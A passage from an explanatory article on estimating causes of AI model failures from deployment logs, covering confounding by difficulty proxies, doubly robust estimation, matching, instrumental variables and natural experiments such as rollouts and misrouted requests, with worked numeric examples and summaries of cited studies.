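| Input and label | Requests | Truly hard | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
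| Short, labelled easy | 3,400 | 6% | 168 | 4.9% |
| Short, labelled hard | 1,600 | 50% | 192 | 12.0% |
| Long, labelled easy | 1,900 | 37% | 226 | 11.9% |
| Long, labelled hard | 3,100 | 90% | 634 | 20.5% |

Long inputs now fail 7.0 points more often among requests labelled easy and 8.5 points more often among those labelled hard. Standardizing to the overall mix of labels (53% easy, 47% hard) gives an adjusted estimate of about 7.7 points. The crude estimate was 10 and the true effect is 2, so the adjustment removes less than a third of the bias. Bias remains because requests with the same label still differ in difficulty. Most hard tasks have long inputs, so most of the hard tasks mislabelled as easy do too.

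Making the difficulty label more accurate reduces the bias only gradually. The adjusted estimate would be 5.5 points with a label that is right 90% of the time and 3.9 points with one that is right 95% of the time, which is still almost twice the true effect. Adding a second 80%-accurate label whose errors are unrelated to those of the first would lower the estimate from 7.7 points to 6.1. Real proxies are often wrong on the same cases, so a second one would usually help less.

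Adjusting for a poor proxy is still usually better than not adjusting. Peña (2021), in *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, recounts Greenland's 1980 argument that the adjusted estimate will lie between the crude estimate and the true effect. The argument concerns a binary confounder and a proxy whose errors are nondifferential, meaning that they depend on neither the condition nor the outcome once the confounder's true value is known. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) warns that a confounder with more than two levels, as difficulty surely has, seems to need further assumptions.

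The same paper describes a correction by Greenland and Lash for analysts who know the proxy's error rates. In the example, let E and H be the numbers of failures among truly easy and truly hard short requests. The label splits them as follows:

0.8E + 0.2H = 168

0.2E + 0.8H = 192

The solution is E = 160 and H = 200, as in the original log. Repeating this for the other counts recovers the true effect of 2 points. The analyst would have to estimate the error rates, for instance with a random audit of the difficulty labels, and small mistakes in those estimates change the result a lot. An analyst who believed the label was right 85% of the time would get a corrected estimate of 4.6 points instead of 2.

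### Choosing a difficulty proxy

Some proxies also change with the condition itself, so that adjusting for them removes part of the effect the analyst is looking for.

| Difficulty proxy | What it misses | Can input length change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic label | Differences in difficulty within a topic | Rarely |
| Text embedding | Difficulty that the wording doesn't reveal | Yes, if it covers attached documents |
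| Estimated human time | Tasks that are quick for people but hard for models | Yes, because people need time to read |
| Other models' failure rate | Differences in ability between the models that tried the task | Yes, if those models receive the same long input |
| Item-response difficulty | Differences between tasks that no model solves | Yes, if the models receive the same long input |

Topic labels are easy to assign but coarse. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) points out that its task categories cannot separate a report that takes five minutes to write from one that takes five days.

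The same study shows how noisy estimates of human time can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks to estimate how long they would take. Its estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Rewording the instructions barely changed its estimates (correlations of 0.89 to 0.93), so consistent estimates aren't necessarily accurate.

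A time estimate used as a proxy for difficulty should be based on the request alone. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate how long an engineer would have needed for work done with Claude Code. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with human estimates on a logarithmic scale, though the check covered only 34 cases. METR wanted to measure time saved, so it told the model to count failed work as zero minutes. An analyst who reused those estimates as a difficulty proxy would therefore be adjusting for the outcome. If the model followed this rule perfectly, requests with a positive estimate would include no failures, and length would appear to have no effect among them.

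A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested how well embeddings and other features predict whether a coding agent will solve a new task. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions based only on each agent's average success rate had an AUC of 0.718. Adding an embedding of the problem statement raised this to 0.755, and including the reference solution raised it to 0.824. A model fitted to the agents' actual results, including those it had to predict, reached 0.945. An operator has no reference solution for a new request, so 0.755 is the relevant figure. Embeddings may be more informative about the difficulty of simple questions.

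Other models' results on the same request measure difficulty more directly, but raw failure rates depend on which models tried it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, separates the difficulty of a task from the ability of the model. Its simplest version, which Ge and colleagues use, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

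*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used a version that also lets tasks differ in how sharply they distinguish strong models from weak ones. On METR's tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much time. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, difficulty explained only 45%. *BRIDGE* left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because their estimated difficulty would have been unreliable. An analyst of failures has more reason to keep such requests, since they may account for many of the failures.

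Operators would also have to pay for the extra runs. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 to run one agent on SWE-bench Verified, or about $0.70 to $1 for each of its 500 tasks. At that price, having ten agents attempt all 10,000 requests in the running example would cost $70,000 to $100,000. But not every model has to attempt every task. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of their model-task pairs, and when they cut this to 15%, the difficulty estimates still correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

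Controlling for other models' results can hide the effect of length, even when those results are accurate. Suppose a second model has the same failure rates as the first on all four kinds of request (4%, 20%, 6% and 22%). A linear regression of the first model's failures on length and the second model's failure rate would give length a coefficient of zero, because the second model's rate already includes the 2 points that length adds. To avoid this, the analyst could give the other models a short version of every request. But once those versions exist, it would be simpler to run the first model on them too.

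### Regression and propensity scores

Standardizing by hand works for one or two features, but ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 kinds of request, many of which would be rare or absent in a log of 10,000. Analysts therefore use a statistical model to pool information across similar requests.

A logistic regression for the running example is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂H

where p is the probability of failure, L is 1 for long inputs and H is 1 for hard tasks. With the correct difficulty labels, the fitted odds ratio for length is 1.24. To turn this into a difference in failure rates, the analyst predicts the failure probability of every request as if its input were long, then as if it were short, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is 12.9 − 10.8 = 2.1 points. It is slightly off because the model assumes the same odds ratio for easy and hard tasks, when the true ratios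 are 1.53 and 1.13. Adding a term for L × H corrects this and gives exactly 2 points.

Instead of modelling failure, an analyst can model the condition. The propensity score is the probability that a request has the condition, given its measured features:

e(X) = P(T = 1 | X)

where T is 1 if the condition is present. In the running example, 1,500 of 5,500 easy tasks and 3,500 of 4,500 hard tasks have long inputs, so the propensity scores are 27% and 78%. Long and short requests with the same score have, on average, the same measured features, so the analyst can compare them on one number instead of dozens.

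Inverse-probability weighting, which also underlies the marginal structural model for repeated searches, counts each long request 1/e(X) times and each short one 1/(1 − e(X)) times:

effect = average of [T × Y / e(X) − (1 − T) × Y / (1 − e(X))]

where Y is 1 for a failure and the average is over all requests. A long easy request counts 3.67 times and a long hard one 1.29 times, so the 5,000 long requests stand in for the full log of 5,500 easy and 4,500 hard ones. Their weighted failure rate is 13.2%, compared with 11.2% for short requests. These are the same figures as before, because with a single two-valued feature weighting and standardization are the same calculation.

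To estimate the effect of shortening long inputs, the analyst counts each long request once and each short one e(X)/(1 − e(X)) times. The weighted short requests then contain 760 failures per 5,000, the number that would remain among the long requests if the operator shortened them.

### The doubly robust estimator

Regression goes wrong if the model for failure is wrong, and weighting goes wrong if the model for the condition is wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines the two so that only one has to be right. Kireyev uses it in this form, averaging over requests:

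m₁(X) − m₀(X) + T × (Y − m₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − T) × (Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

Here m₁(X) and m₀(X) are the failure rates that a regression predicts with and without the condition (Kireyev's outcome is instead whether the user writes again). The remaining terms correct the difference between these two rates using the weighted prediction errors.

Suppose the regression omits difficulty and predicts a failure rate of 17.2% for every long request and 7.2% for every short one, which reproduces the crude difference of 10 points. If the propensity scores are right, the weighted failure rates are 13.2% for long requests and 11.2% for short ones, so the prediction errors average −4 and +4 points. The corrected estimate is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 points. If the regression is right but the propensity scores are wrong, the errors average zero for every kind of request and the estimate is again 2. If both models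 omit difficulty, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 10.

Analysts often use flexible machine-learning models for both parts. Such a model can fit its training data so closely that its prediction errors, and the correction calculated from them, almost vanish. Cross-fitting prevents this by predicting each conversation with models that were not trained on it. Kireyev splits the conversations into five groups, trains the models on four and makes predictions for the fifth, then repeats this until every conversation has a prediction.

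An analyst should also check which conversations the average covers. Kireyev sets out to estimate the effect of a refusal on the conversations in which the model refused, but the formula as printed estimates the average effect over all the conversations analysed. The two can differ if the effect varies between conversations.

None of this protects against an unmeasured confounder. Both models use the same features X. If X contains only the 80% difficulty label, the regression can predict every failure rate in the earlier table exactly and the propensity model can be equally accurate, yet the doubly robust estimate will still be 7.7 points. Each model correctly describes requests with a given label, but long and short requests with the same label still aren't comparable. Kireyev compares four estimators and acknowledges that their agreement is no evidence that the features capture all confounding,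 because all four assume they do.

### When long and short requests barely overlap

All these methods need overlap. Suppose the log had no easy tasks with long inputs. A linear regression would apply the 2-point effect from the hard tasks and predict that long easy tasks fail 6% of the time. A logistic regression would apply the hard tasks' odds ratio and predict 4.5%. Both models fit the remaining three groups perfectly, so the log can't show which prediction is right. The analyst can still estimate the effect for hard tasks but has to say that the result covers only those.

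Weighting makes poor overlap easier to notice. If the log contained ten long easy requests instead of 1,500, each would count 401 times. One more failure among those ten would raise the estimated failure rate for long inputs by 4.7 points. The effective sample size summarizes the problem:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size after weighting is about 3,850 for the 5,000 long requests in the original example. It drops to 45 if only ten of the long requests are easy, even though the log still has 3,510 long requests.

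Kireyev treats an estimate as too imprecise if the effective sample size of the group with the condition is below 100. One model in the study, Llama-2-13b-chat, refused 68% of the risky requests it received, and nearly half of those requests had an estimated refusal probability above 0.9. Kireyev left the model out of the main results because it had answered so few comparable requests. Users may create the same problem for an operator. If nearly everyone switches on a reasoning mode for hard mathematics, the log contains little evidence of how the model would do without it.

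Kireyev limits extreme weights by clipping propensity scores to between 0.02 and 0.98, so no request has a weight above 50. Dropping requests with extreme scores also limits the weights, but it changes the estimand.

Overlap can also look poor because of how the analyst measured the features. An embedding of the whole request, including a 100-page attachment, may reveal the input length almost perfectly. The propensity scores will then be close to 0 or 1 even if similar tasks occur at both lengths. Embedding only the user's instructions would reduce this problem but would miss whatever makes the attachment hard.

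The usual check on the weights is covariate balance, which compares the features of the two groups after weighting. In the running example, 70% of long requests and 20% of short ones are hard. Weighting on true difficulty brings both to 45%. Weighting on a label that is 80% accurate also appears to work, since 47% of each group is then labeled "hard". But 62% of the long requests and 27% of the short ones would truly be hard after this weighting. A balance check covers only the features the analyst includes. It is more informative when these include a measure not used to build the weights, such as expert ratings of difficulty for a random sample.

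### Learning from logs which model to use

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, applied these methods to routing, the choice of which model should answer each prompt. A log shows only how the chosen model did, and the choice may have depended on the prompt. Tsiourvas and colleagues assume overlap, no unmeasured confounding once the prompt's embedding is known, and that the model chosen for one prompt doesn't affect results on another. They then estimate how well model t would do on prompt x:

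estimate = r(t, x) + (y − r(t, x)) / p(t | x) if the log used model t, and r(t, x) otherwise

where r is a regression prediction, y is the observed result and p(t | x) is the propensity score for model t. This is the doubly robust estimator for more than two options.

The team tested the approach on two public collections, RouterBench with 11 models and SPROUT with 13. Both contain every model's answer to every prompt, so they could simulate a log by keeping one answer per prompt, then check each routing decision against the full data. The table shows the results on SPROUT when cost doesn't matter, using embeddings from the language model BERT.

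| Method for learning to route | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Baseline that ignores selection | 66.9 |
| Separate regression for each model | 83.3 |
| Regression on doubly robust estimates | 83.5 |
| The paper's best method | 85.0 |
| Training on every model's answers | 86.0 |

The baseline scored 19 points below a router trained on the full data. Across both collections and two kinds of embedding, the shortfall ranged from 12 to 27 points. Tsiourvas and colleagues conclude that routers must account for selection. But ordinary regression closed most of the gap on SPROUT, and the doubly robust estimates added only 0.2 points. From the paper's brief description, the baseline also seems much like a separate regression for each model when cost doesn't matter, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point gap comes from selection and how much from other differences between the two methods.

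The artificial log also departs from the paper's assumptions. The chance of keeping a model's answer was proportional to e^a, where a is that model's accuracy on that prompt. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, right answers were about 2.7 times as likely to enter the log. An embedding can't fully predict which answers will be right, so some confounding remained after adjustment. The embeddings also contained information that an operator would rarely have, because the researchers put the name of the source dataset, a strong hint about difficulty, in front of each prompt.

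This confounding may do little harm to routing. Among prompts with similar embeddings, a model with 50% accuracy would appear in the log to have about 73%, and a model with 70% accuracy would appear to have about 86%. A router would still choose the better model. But an operator who used the same log to predict how much switching models would reduce the failure rate would expect a drop of 13 percentage points instead of 20.

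## What is gained by comparing near-identical requests?

Matching relies less on a statistical model of how requests differ than regression and weighting do, though those methods can use almost every request in the log. The analyst pairs each request that has the condition with a similar one that lacks it, ideally from the same user and month, then checks that the pairs are alike before comparing failure rates. This order stops anyone from choosing pairs because they give a convenient answer.

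In the running example, the analyst could pair each long request with a short one of the same difficulty. There are enough short easy requests for all 1,500 long easy ones, but only 1,000 short hard requests for the 3,500 long hard ones. In the resulting 2,500 pairs, 12.4% of long requests and 10.4% of short ones fail, so the estimate is the true 2 points. But this pairing discards half the log. Easy tasks also make up 60% of the pairs, compared with 30% of all long requests, so the estimate would not apply to long requests in general if length had different effects on easy and hard tasks. Reusing each short hard request three or four times would keep every long request, but the result would depend heavily on those 1,000 short ones.

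### Finding pairs in text

Exact repeats make the best pairs if their attachments and settings also match, but they are rare. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, describes exact matching on text as nearly impossible. Analysts therefore usually compare embeddings and accept a pair if its similarity is above a cut-off. The common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

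A strict similarity cut-off gives better pairs but fewer of them. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) compared more than 100 ways of matching documents and asked people to judge the results. They found this trade-off, although many methods produced neither the best matches nor the most. More detailed representations of the text make good matches harder to find, because fewer documents agree on every detail. Mozer and colleagues recommend having people read the pairs, because it is easier to tell whether two texts concern the same thing than to interpret balance statistics.

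Pairing requests with equal propensity scores instead can match dissimilar tasks, because a request about a contract and one about a novel can be equally likely to have long inputs. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) warns that matching on a score estimated from text is biased in general when the text only partly reveals the real confounder.

Requests with similar wording can also differ in difficulty. "Fix the failing test" may refer to a typo or to a fault that appears only when two processes run at once. Suppose that in the running example, wording indicates difficulty only as well as the label that is right 80% of the time. Matching every long request to a short one with the same label would then give an estimate of about 7.9 points, hardly better than the crude 10. A reviewer who saw only the wording would approve those pairs, so reviewers need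 to see the attached files too.

### Comparing a task or a user with itself

If a log contains several requests for the same task, a regression can give each task its own baseline failure rate, called a fixed effect:

failure = α(task) + β × (long input) + ε

The baseline α absorbs everything constant about the task, including unmeasured difficulty. The estimate of β comes entirely from tasks that occur with both long and short inputs. Baselines for broad task categories remove much less confounding.

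Conditional logistic regression does the same for odds. The table shows the expected outcomes, rounded, for the 2,500 pairs in the running example.

| Outcome of the pair | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the long request fails | 86 | 176 | 262 |
| Only the short request fails | 56 | 156 | 212 |
| Both fail or both succeed | 1,358 | 668 | 2,026 |

The method uses only the pairs in which exactly one request failed. Difficulty multiplies the odds of failure for both requests in a pair by the same factor, so it cancels, and the odds ratio for length is 262/212 = 1.24, compared with a crude odds ratio of 2.68. An ordinary logistic regression with a separate baseline for every pair would give about 1.53, the square of the correct ratio, because two requests are too few to estimate each baseline. The difference in failure rates is calculated over all the pairs and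 is (262 − 212)/2,500 = 2 percentage points.

User fixed effects remove stable differences between people, such as skill, but not differences between one person's tasks. If every user in the running example brought the same mix of requests, comparing each user's long requests with their short ones would still give an estimate of 10 points.

The case-crossover design has the same strength and weakness. Epidemiologists use it to look for triggers of sudden events, for instance by comparing what patients did in the hour before a heart attack with what they did at the same time the previous day. In a deployment log, the analyst compares a user's failed request with an earlier successful one. Suppose only the failed request was long for 120 users, and only the earlier one was long for 60 users. The odds ratio is then 120/60 = 2.

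Users may write longer requests as time passes. To check, the analyst can take pairs of successful requests that are equally far apart in time. If only the later request is long in 90 of these pairs and only the earlier one in 60, time alone accounts for a ratio of 1.5, and dividing the uncorrected odds ratio of 2 by 1.5 gives 1.33. Comparing the failure with a later request would cause a different problem, because the user may have shortened the input in response to the failure. Even with the time correction and an earlier request, the comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty. If all users in the running example had the same mix of requests, the case-crossover odds ratio would be 2.68, the same as the crude one.

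### Refused and answered prompts

Models sample their responses, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. Kireyev's study of refusals uses this variation. One request, for a synopsis of an invented episode based on the film *Encanto*, appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The model refused nine times and complied once. The study compares conversations by whether the model's first response was a refusal, and measures whether the user sent another message in the same conversation.

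The data cover 354,127 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, involving 15 models. Four models appear in two pools of conversations, making 19 combinations of model and pool. Kireyev analysed only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, a low threshold for possibly harmful content, because most refusals occur there. Thirteen combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. The study estimated the effect in four ways.

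| Estimator | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score matching | Prompts with similar moderation scores | Pairs may concern unrelated subjects |
| Embedding and score matching | Prompts with similar content and scores | Discards many refusals |
| Doubly robust | All the prompts, using estimated chances of refusal | Extrapolates when refusal is almost certain or very unlikely |
| Trimmed doubly robust | Prompts with a 10% to 90% estimated chance of refusal | Covers fewer prompts |

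Matching on the score alone can pair unrelated requests, such as one for Python code to destroy the world and an exam question about a facial nerve. Also matching on the embedding prevents such pairs but discards a lot of data. For Vicuna-13b, it left 61 pairs from 537 refusals. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, it left 330 pairs, which gave an estimated loss of 30.6 percentage points, compared with 17.4 from the doubly robust method. The two estimates cover different sets of prompts, and the larger one applies only to refusals that have a close match.

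Kireyev therefore uses the doubly robust estimates as the main results. Refusals made users less likely to continue in seven of the 13 combinations, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjustment changed the estimates substantially for some models. Users of Koala-13b continued 21 points less often after refusals than after answers, but the adjusted difference was 3 points and not statistically significant. Refusals were concentrated among risky prompts, and users who sent those prompts were less likely to continue whatever the model did.

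The main results use all the risky prompts, many of which have no close match. They therefore rely less on sampling randomness than the idea behind the study suggests, and depend on the embedding and moderation score capturing everything that affects both refusal and continuation. Even matched prompts can differ in ways that matter. In one pair, the first prompt asked for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours and the second asked for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. The model may have refused one because of its wording.

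Pairs of requests with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 come closer to random assignment of refusals. Among these pairs, the estimated loss for the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo was 11.7 points, close to the main estimate of 13.4. For the January 2024 version, it was only 3.3 points, compared with a main estimate of 9.8, and the interval included zero. The evidence that refusal itself causes users to leave is therefore much stronger for the November version.

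Repeated prompts often come from the same person. In the three largest WildChat combinations, 77% to 84% of matched pairs came from one IP address, which the study treats as one user. Comparing conversations from the same user removes differences between users, but one conversation may affect the other. Someone who is refused may open a new conversation, paste in the same prompt, get an answer and carry on. The log then contains an abandoned conversation after a refusal and a continued one after an answer, although the user never left. Kireyev acknowledges this problem, and that grouping conversations by user widens the confidence intervals without removing it.

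When Kireyev matched refusals only with other users' prompts, the estimated loss for the November version of GPT-4-Turbo rose from 11.9 to 27.6 points. The prompts in the new pairs were less similar, so the two figures are hard to compare. The check also misses users who restart elsewhere, because their refused conversations still count as abandoned.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, users appeared 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, though the interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2. 41% of the messages users sent after its refusals were empty, which made the model respond again, often with what it had just refused. Across all 13 combinations, 78% of the non-empty messages after refusals repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal, so a user who continues is not necessarily satisfied.

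Kireyev names several other threats. The embedding may miss features of style or signs of an attempt to bypass safety rules that influence both the model and the user. The unrecorded temperature settings in LMSYS-Chat-1M could also be a confounder. Refusals also vary, and on the November GPT-4-Turbo short ones led to a loss of 16.6 points and long ones to a loss of 9.6. A model judge decided which responses were refusals, and with a different judge, the loss for Vicuna-13b fell from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant.

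Changes over time seem to be a smaller concern. The November GPT-4-Turbo's refusal rate rose from 8.4% to 25.4% in four months, but adding the date to the analysis changed the estimates for the three largest combinations by at most 0.13 points.

### What a model's randomness can and cannot vary

Kireyev's results concern what users do after a refusal, not what makes a model fail. An analyst could use the same design to study failures if the suspected cause were something the model does, such as calling a tool or asking for clarification. The design would not work for features of the user's request, such as its length or whether it is a legal or medical question, because sampling does not change the request.

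When near-identical requests differ in length, the difference comes from the users. Suppose two people ask how to end a contract, and one attaches the whole document while the other attaches only the two relevant pages. The second person has already done part of the work by finding those pages. A matched comparison would attribute the benefit of that work to the shorter input.

An analyst studying the model's own actions doesn't have to search for repeated prompts. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) describe each sampled response as a "micro experiment", because the model could have responded differently. They propose recording at least one response that the user did not see and how likely it was compared with the one shown. If those probabilities are unavailable, the analyst can rerun the logged prompt several times and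 count how often the model takes the action being studied.

Suppose calling a search tool first always lowers a model's failure rate by 5 points. The model searches more often when answering news questions, which are harder for it.

| Type of question | Requests | Searches | Failure rate with search | Failure rate without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1,000 | 80% | 40% | 45% |
| Other | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 10% |
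| **All** | **2,000** | **50%** | **33%** | **17%** |

The crude estimate is that searching adds 16 points to the failure rate. Replaying the requests would show that the model searches 80% of the time for some and 20% for others. Comparing responses with and without a search, among requests with the same search frequency, gives the correct reduction of 5 points, even if nobody has labelled the news questions. This frequency estimates the true propensity score given everything in the prompt, so the analyst doesn't need a proxy for difficulty. The analyst does have to leave out prompts on which the model always or never searches.

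Athey and colleagues use inverse-probability weights. Estimating these weights from a fixed number of replays would make them too large on average, so the researchers replay the prompt until the logged action has occurred a set number of times. If the logged action is a search and the fifth search comes on the twentieth replay, the weight is 20/5 = 4.

The replays must use the same model version, prompt and settings as the original, and Athey and colleagues suggest checking this against the log. If they match, then among requests where the model searches in 30% of replays, about 30% of the original responses should also include a search.

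The estimate includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany the action. If responses with a search are also longer and more cautious, it includes the effects of length and caution. Athey and colleagues argue that this combined effect is the relevant one for a developer who wants the model to take the action more often. The estimate would be a poor guide for an operator planning to remove the search tool, because responses might lose only the search and remain cautious.

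Sampling gives the clearest comparison for the first action, before the runs diverge. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical study that randomly assigns people to a polite or a rude chatbot. A therapist might calm the rude chatbot down, while an internet troll might provoke it further. Random assignment identifies the effect of being given the rude chatbot, but not the effect of the rudeness in the conversation, which depends partly on the person. An agent's later tool calls similarly depend on what happened earlier in the run, so to compare them an analyst would have to rerun the model from the same history.

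### Do agents fail because they stray from the usual tools?

Lee's study of agents applies the logic of conditional logistic regression to repeated runs. Of the combinations of model and task with three runs, 65.0% always failed and 12.5% always succeeded, so only the remaining 22.5% contribute to the comparison. In these, successful runs stayed closer to the usual tools, and Lee concludes that departing from those tools causes failure.

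An early mistake may cause both the straying and the failure, but the measure of straying may also include the failure itself. In one of the study's examples, the agent had to create a milestone on GitHub. Agents usually used one tool to fetch data, another to write a file and a third to declare the task finished. The failed run never wrote the file. An agent that doesn't finish will tend to skip the tools that successful agents use at the end, which could also explain why the gap between successful and failed runs appeared so late. Leaving those tools out of the measure would test this.

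The comparison is cleaner at the first tool call, because every run of a model on a task starts from the same point. Runs that began with a less common tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, about the same as the average for these mixed combinations. Lee presents this as evidence that the random sampling is unrelated to success. It also means an unusual choice had no detectable effect at the one point where sampling assigned it at random. This is not a direct test of straying, because a less common first tool can still be one of the usual tools for the task. The timing of the first departure from the usual tools was also unrelated to success (correlation −0.020).

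Lee reports that an unusual tool call made another one 22.7 percentage points more likely at the next step, and interprets this as self-reinforcing drift. A lasting problem would produce the same pattern. For example, if a website stops responding, an agent may try several unusual tools in a row, and the outage would cause both the tool calls and the failure.

The study also estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This 8.8-point gain comes from a statistical model, not actual restarts, and assumes that the new runs would use tools as successful runs do. About 49% of all runs in the mixed combinations succeeded, so restarted runs that matched this average would gain about 4 points even if the choice of tools had no effect. An experiment would therefore need to compare runs steered towards the usual tools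 with runs that are simply restarted.

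## When does a deployment provide a natural experiment?

Matching and adjustment correct only for differences that the analyst can measure. In a natural experiment, an event or rule changes the condition being studied for reasons unrelated to the task or the user, so task difficulty should be similar across the groups being compared, even if it wasn't measured. Many events and rules in a deployment could qualify, including gradual rollouts, routing rules, outages and bugs, but the reasons for the change are often related to the task or the user in ways that aren't obvious.

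### A rollout that changes tool use

Suppose an operator gives a random half of users a new setting that makes an agent more likely to search the web. The agent searches on 30% of requests under the old setting and 50% under the new one, and the failure rate is 12% under the old and 11% under the new. The table shows one set of requests that would produce these figures.

| When the agent searches | Share of requests | Failure rate, old setting | Failure rate, new setting |
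|---|---|---|---|
| Under both settings | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Only under the new setting | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Under neither setting | 50% | 7% | 7% |
| **All requests** | **100%** | **12%** | **11%** |

The analyst can't tell which requests belong in which row, but doesn't need to. If the setting affects failure only by causing more searches, the whole drop comes from the 20% of requests whose tool use changed:

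effect = change in failure rate / change in search rate = −1 / 0.20 = −5 points

This is an instrumental-variables estimate, with the setting as the instrument. The crude estimate would have the wrong sign, because under the new setting 15% of requests with a search fail, compared with 7% of those without one.

Random assignment does not guarantee that the setting affects failures only through searches. If the setting also changes the agent's instructions, and the new wording alone lowers the failure rate by half a point, then searching lowers it by only 2.5 points. The formula still gives 5, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies the side effect by five. The division also multiplies the random error, so with 10,000 requests under each setting, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −9.4 to −0.6 points. The formula also assumes that the new setting never makes the agent skip a search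 it would otherwise have made. The result does not apply to requests on which the agent would search under both settings or under neither.

*Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) describes a live experiment at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Two groups of users had the same model, but only one group's agent had semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact text. Retention of the agent's code in users' projects was 0.3% higher with the tool, and 2.6% higher in projects of at least 1,000 files. Jain attributes the small overall effect partly to the many requests that need no search. If the agent used the tool on a quarter of requests, the estimate for those requests would be 0.3/0.25 = 1.2%. Jain doesn't give the actual share, so the larger effect in big projects could mean that the agent searched more often there or that each search helped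 more. Having the tool may also change how an agent uses its other tools, even on requests where it never calls semantic search.

A tool's value depends on the rest of the system. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that a similar tool cut task time by 2% without changing quality. Cursor has since moved away from semantic search. It explains in the forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?* that newer models such as Composer 2.5 are tuned for exact-text search. It adds in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?* that it no longer builds the index semantic search needs. An analyst who compared Cursor's failures before and after the tool disappeared could therefore mistake the effect of a new model for the effect of losing the tool.

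### Why a model update is a poor instrument

A new model may search much more often than the old one, but it also differs in many other ways. Suppose the search rate rises from 30% to 50% after an update and failures fall from 12% to 8%. Dividing the change in failures by the change in the search rate would give −4/0.20 = −20 points, but this would wrongly attribute the effect of every improvement in the model to searching. Giving the new model to a random half of users would not help, because it would identify only the effect of the whole update.

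Developers also tend to release several changes together. The Zara interview agent studied by Zhang and Esposito received a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a large prompt revision in a single April deployment. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt instruction to keep messages short, which shipped alongside Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Anthropic later removed prompt lines to test their effects, and one evaluation showed that the instruction had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Comparing Opus 4.7's first days with Opus 4.6 a week earlier would have mixed the effect of the new model with that of the instruction.

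### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Infrastructure faults can change how a system handles a request without anyone choosing the change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic says the misrouted requests got worse responses but gives no failure rates for the two groups.

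Users didn't know about the fault, and Anthropic's account contains no evidence that harder tasks were more likely to go to the wrong server. But assignment was not fully random. Routing was "sticky", so follow-ups usually went to the same server as the earlier request. Longer conversations therefore contributed more misrouted requests, and a bad answer may lead to more follow-ups. Exposure also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and these platforms may attract different tasks.

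Comparing affected and unaffected users would be worse because the affected group would contain far more heavy users. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message. If each conversation had a 5% chance of misrouting, a user with 20 conversations would have a 64% chance of being affected, compared with 5% for a user with one.

The best comparison would use the first request of each conversation, on the same platform and in the same hour, and treat everything later in the conversation as a possible result of that first assignment. Using only data from before 25 August would leave fewer requests but exclude two more bugs that Anthropic introduced on 25 and 26 August. The comparison would estimate the effect of the server configuration on short requests, not the effect of input length. That effect still matters for studies of length because correctly routed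 long inputs also go to those servers, so long and short requests differ in configuration as well as length.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a later investigation of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, after users complained that it had got worse. The team modelled hourly user retention from features of requests, including hardware, server cluster and software version. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them. The retention model gave this finding some support. The evaluations are better evidence because they hold the tasks fixed, whereas users on older machines may have differed in location or in when they worked. A separate bug, which could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so it would barely change the average failure rate over all sessions.

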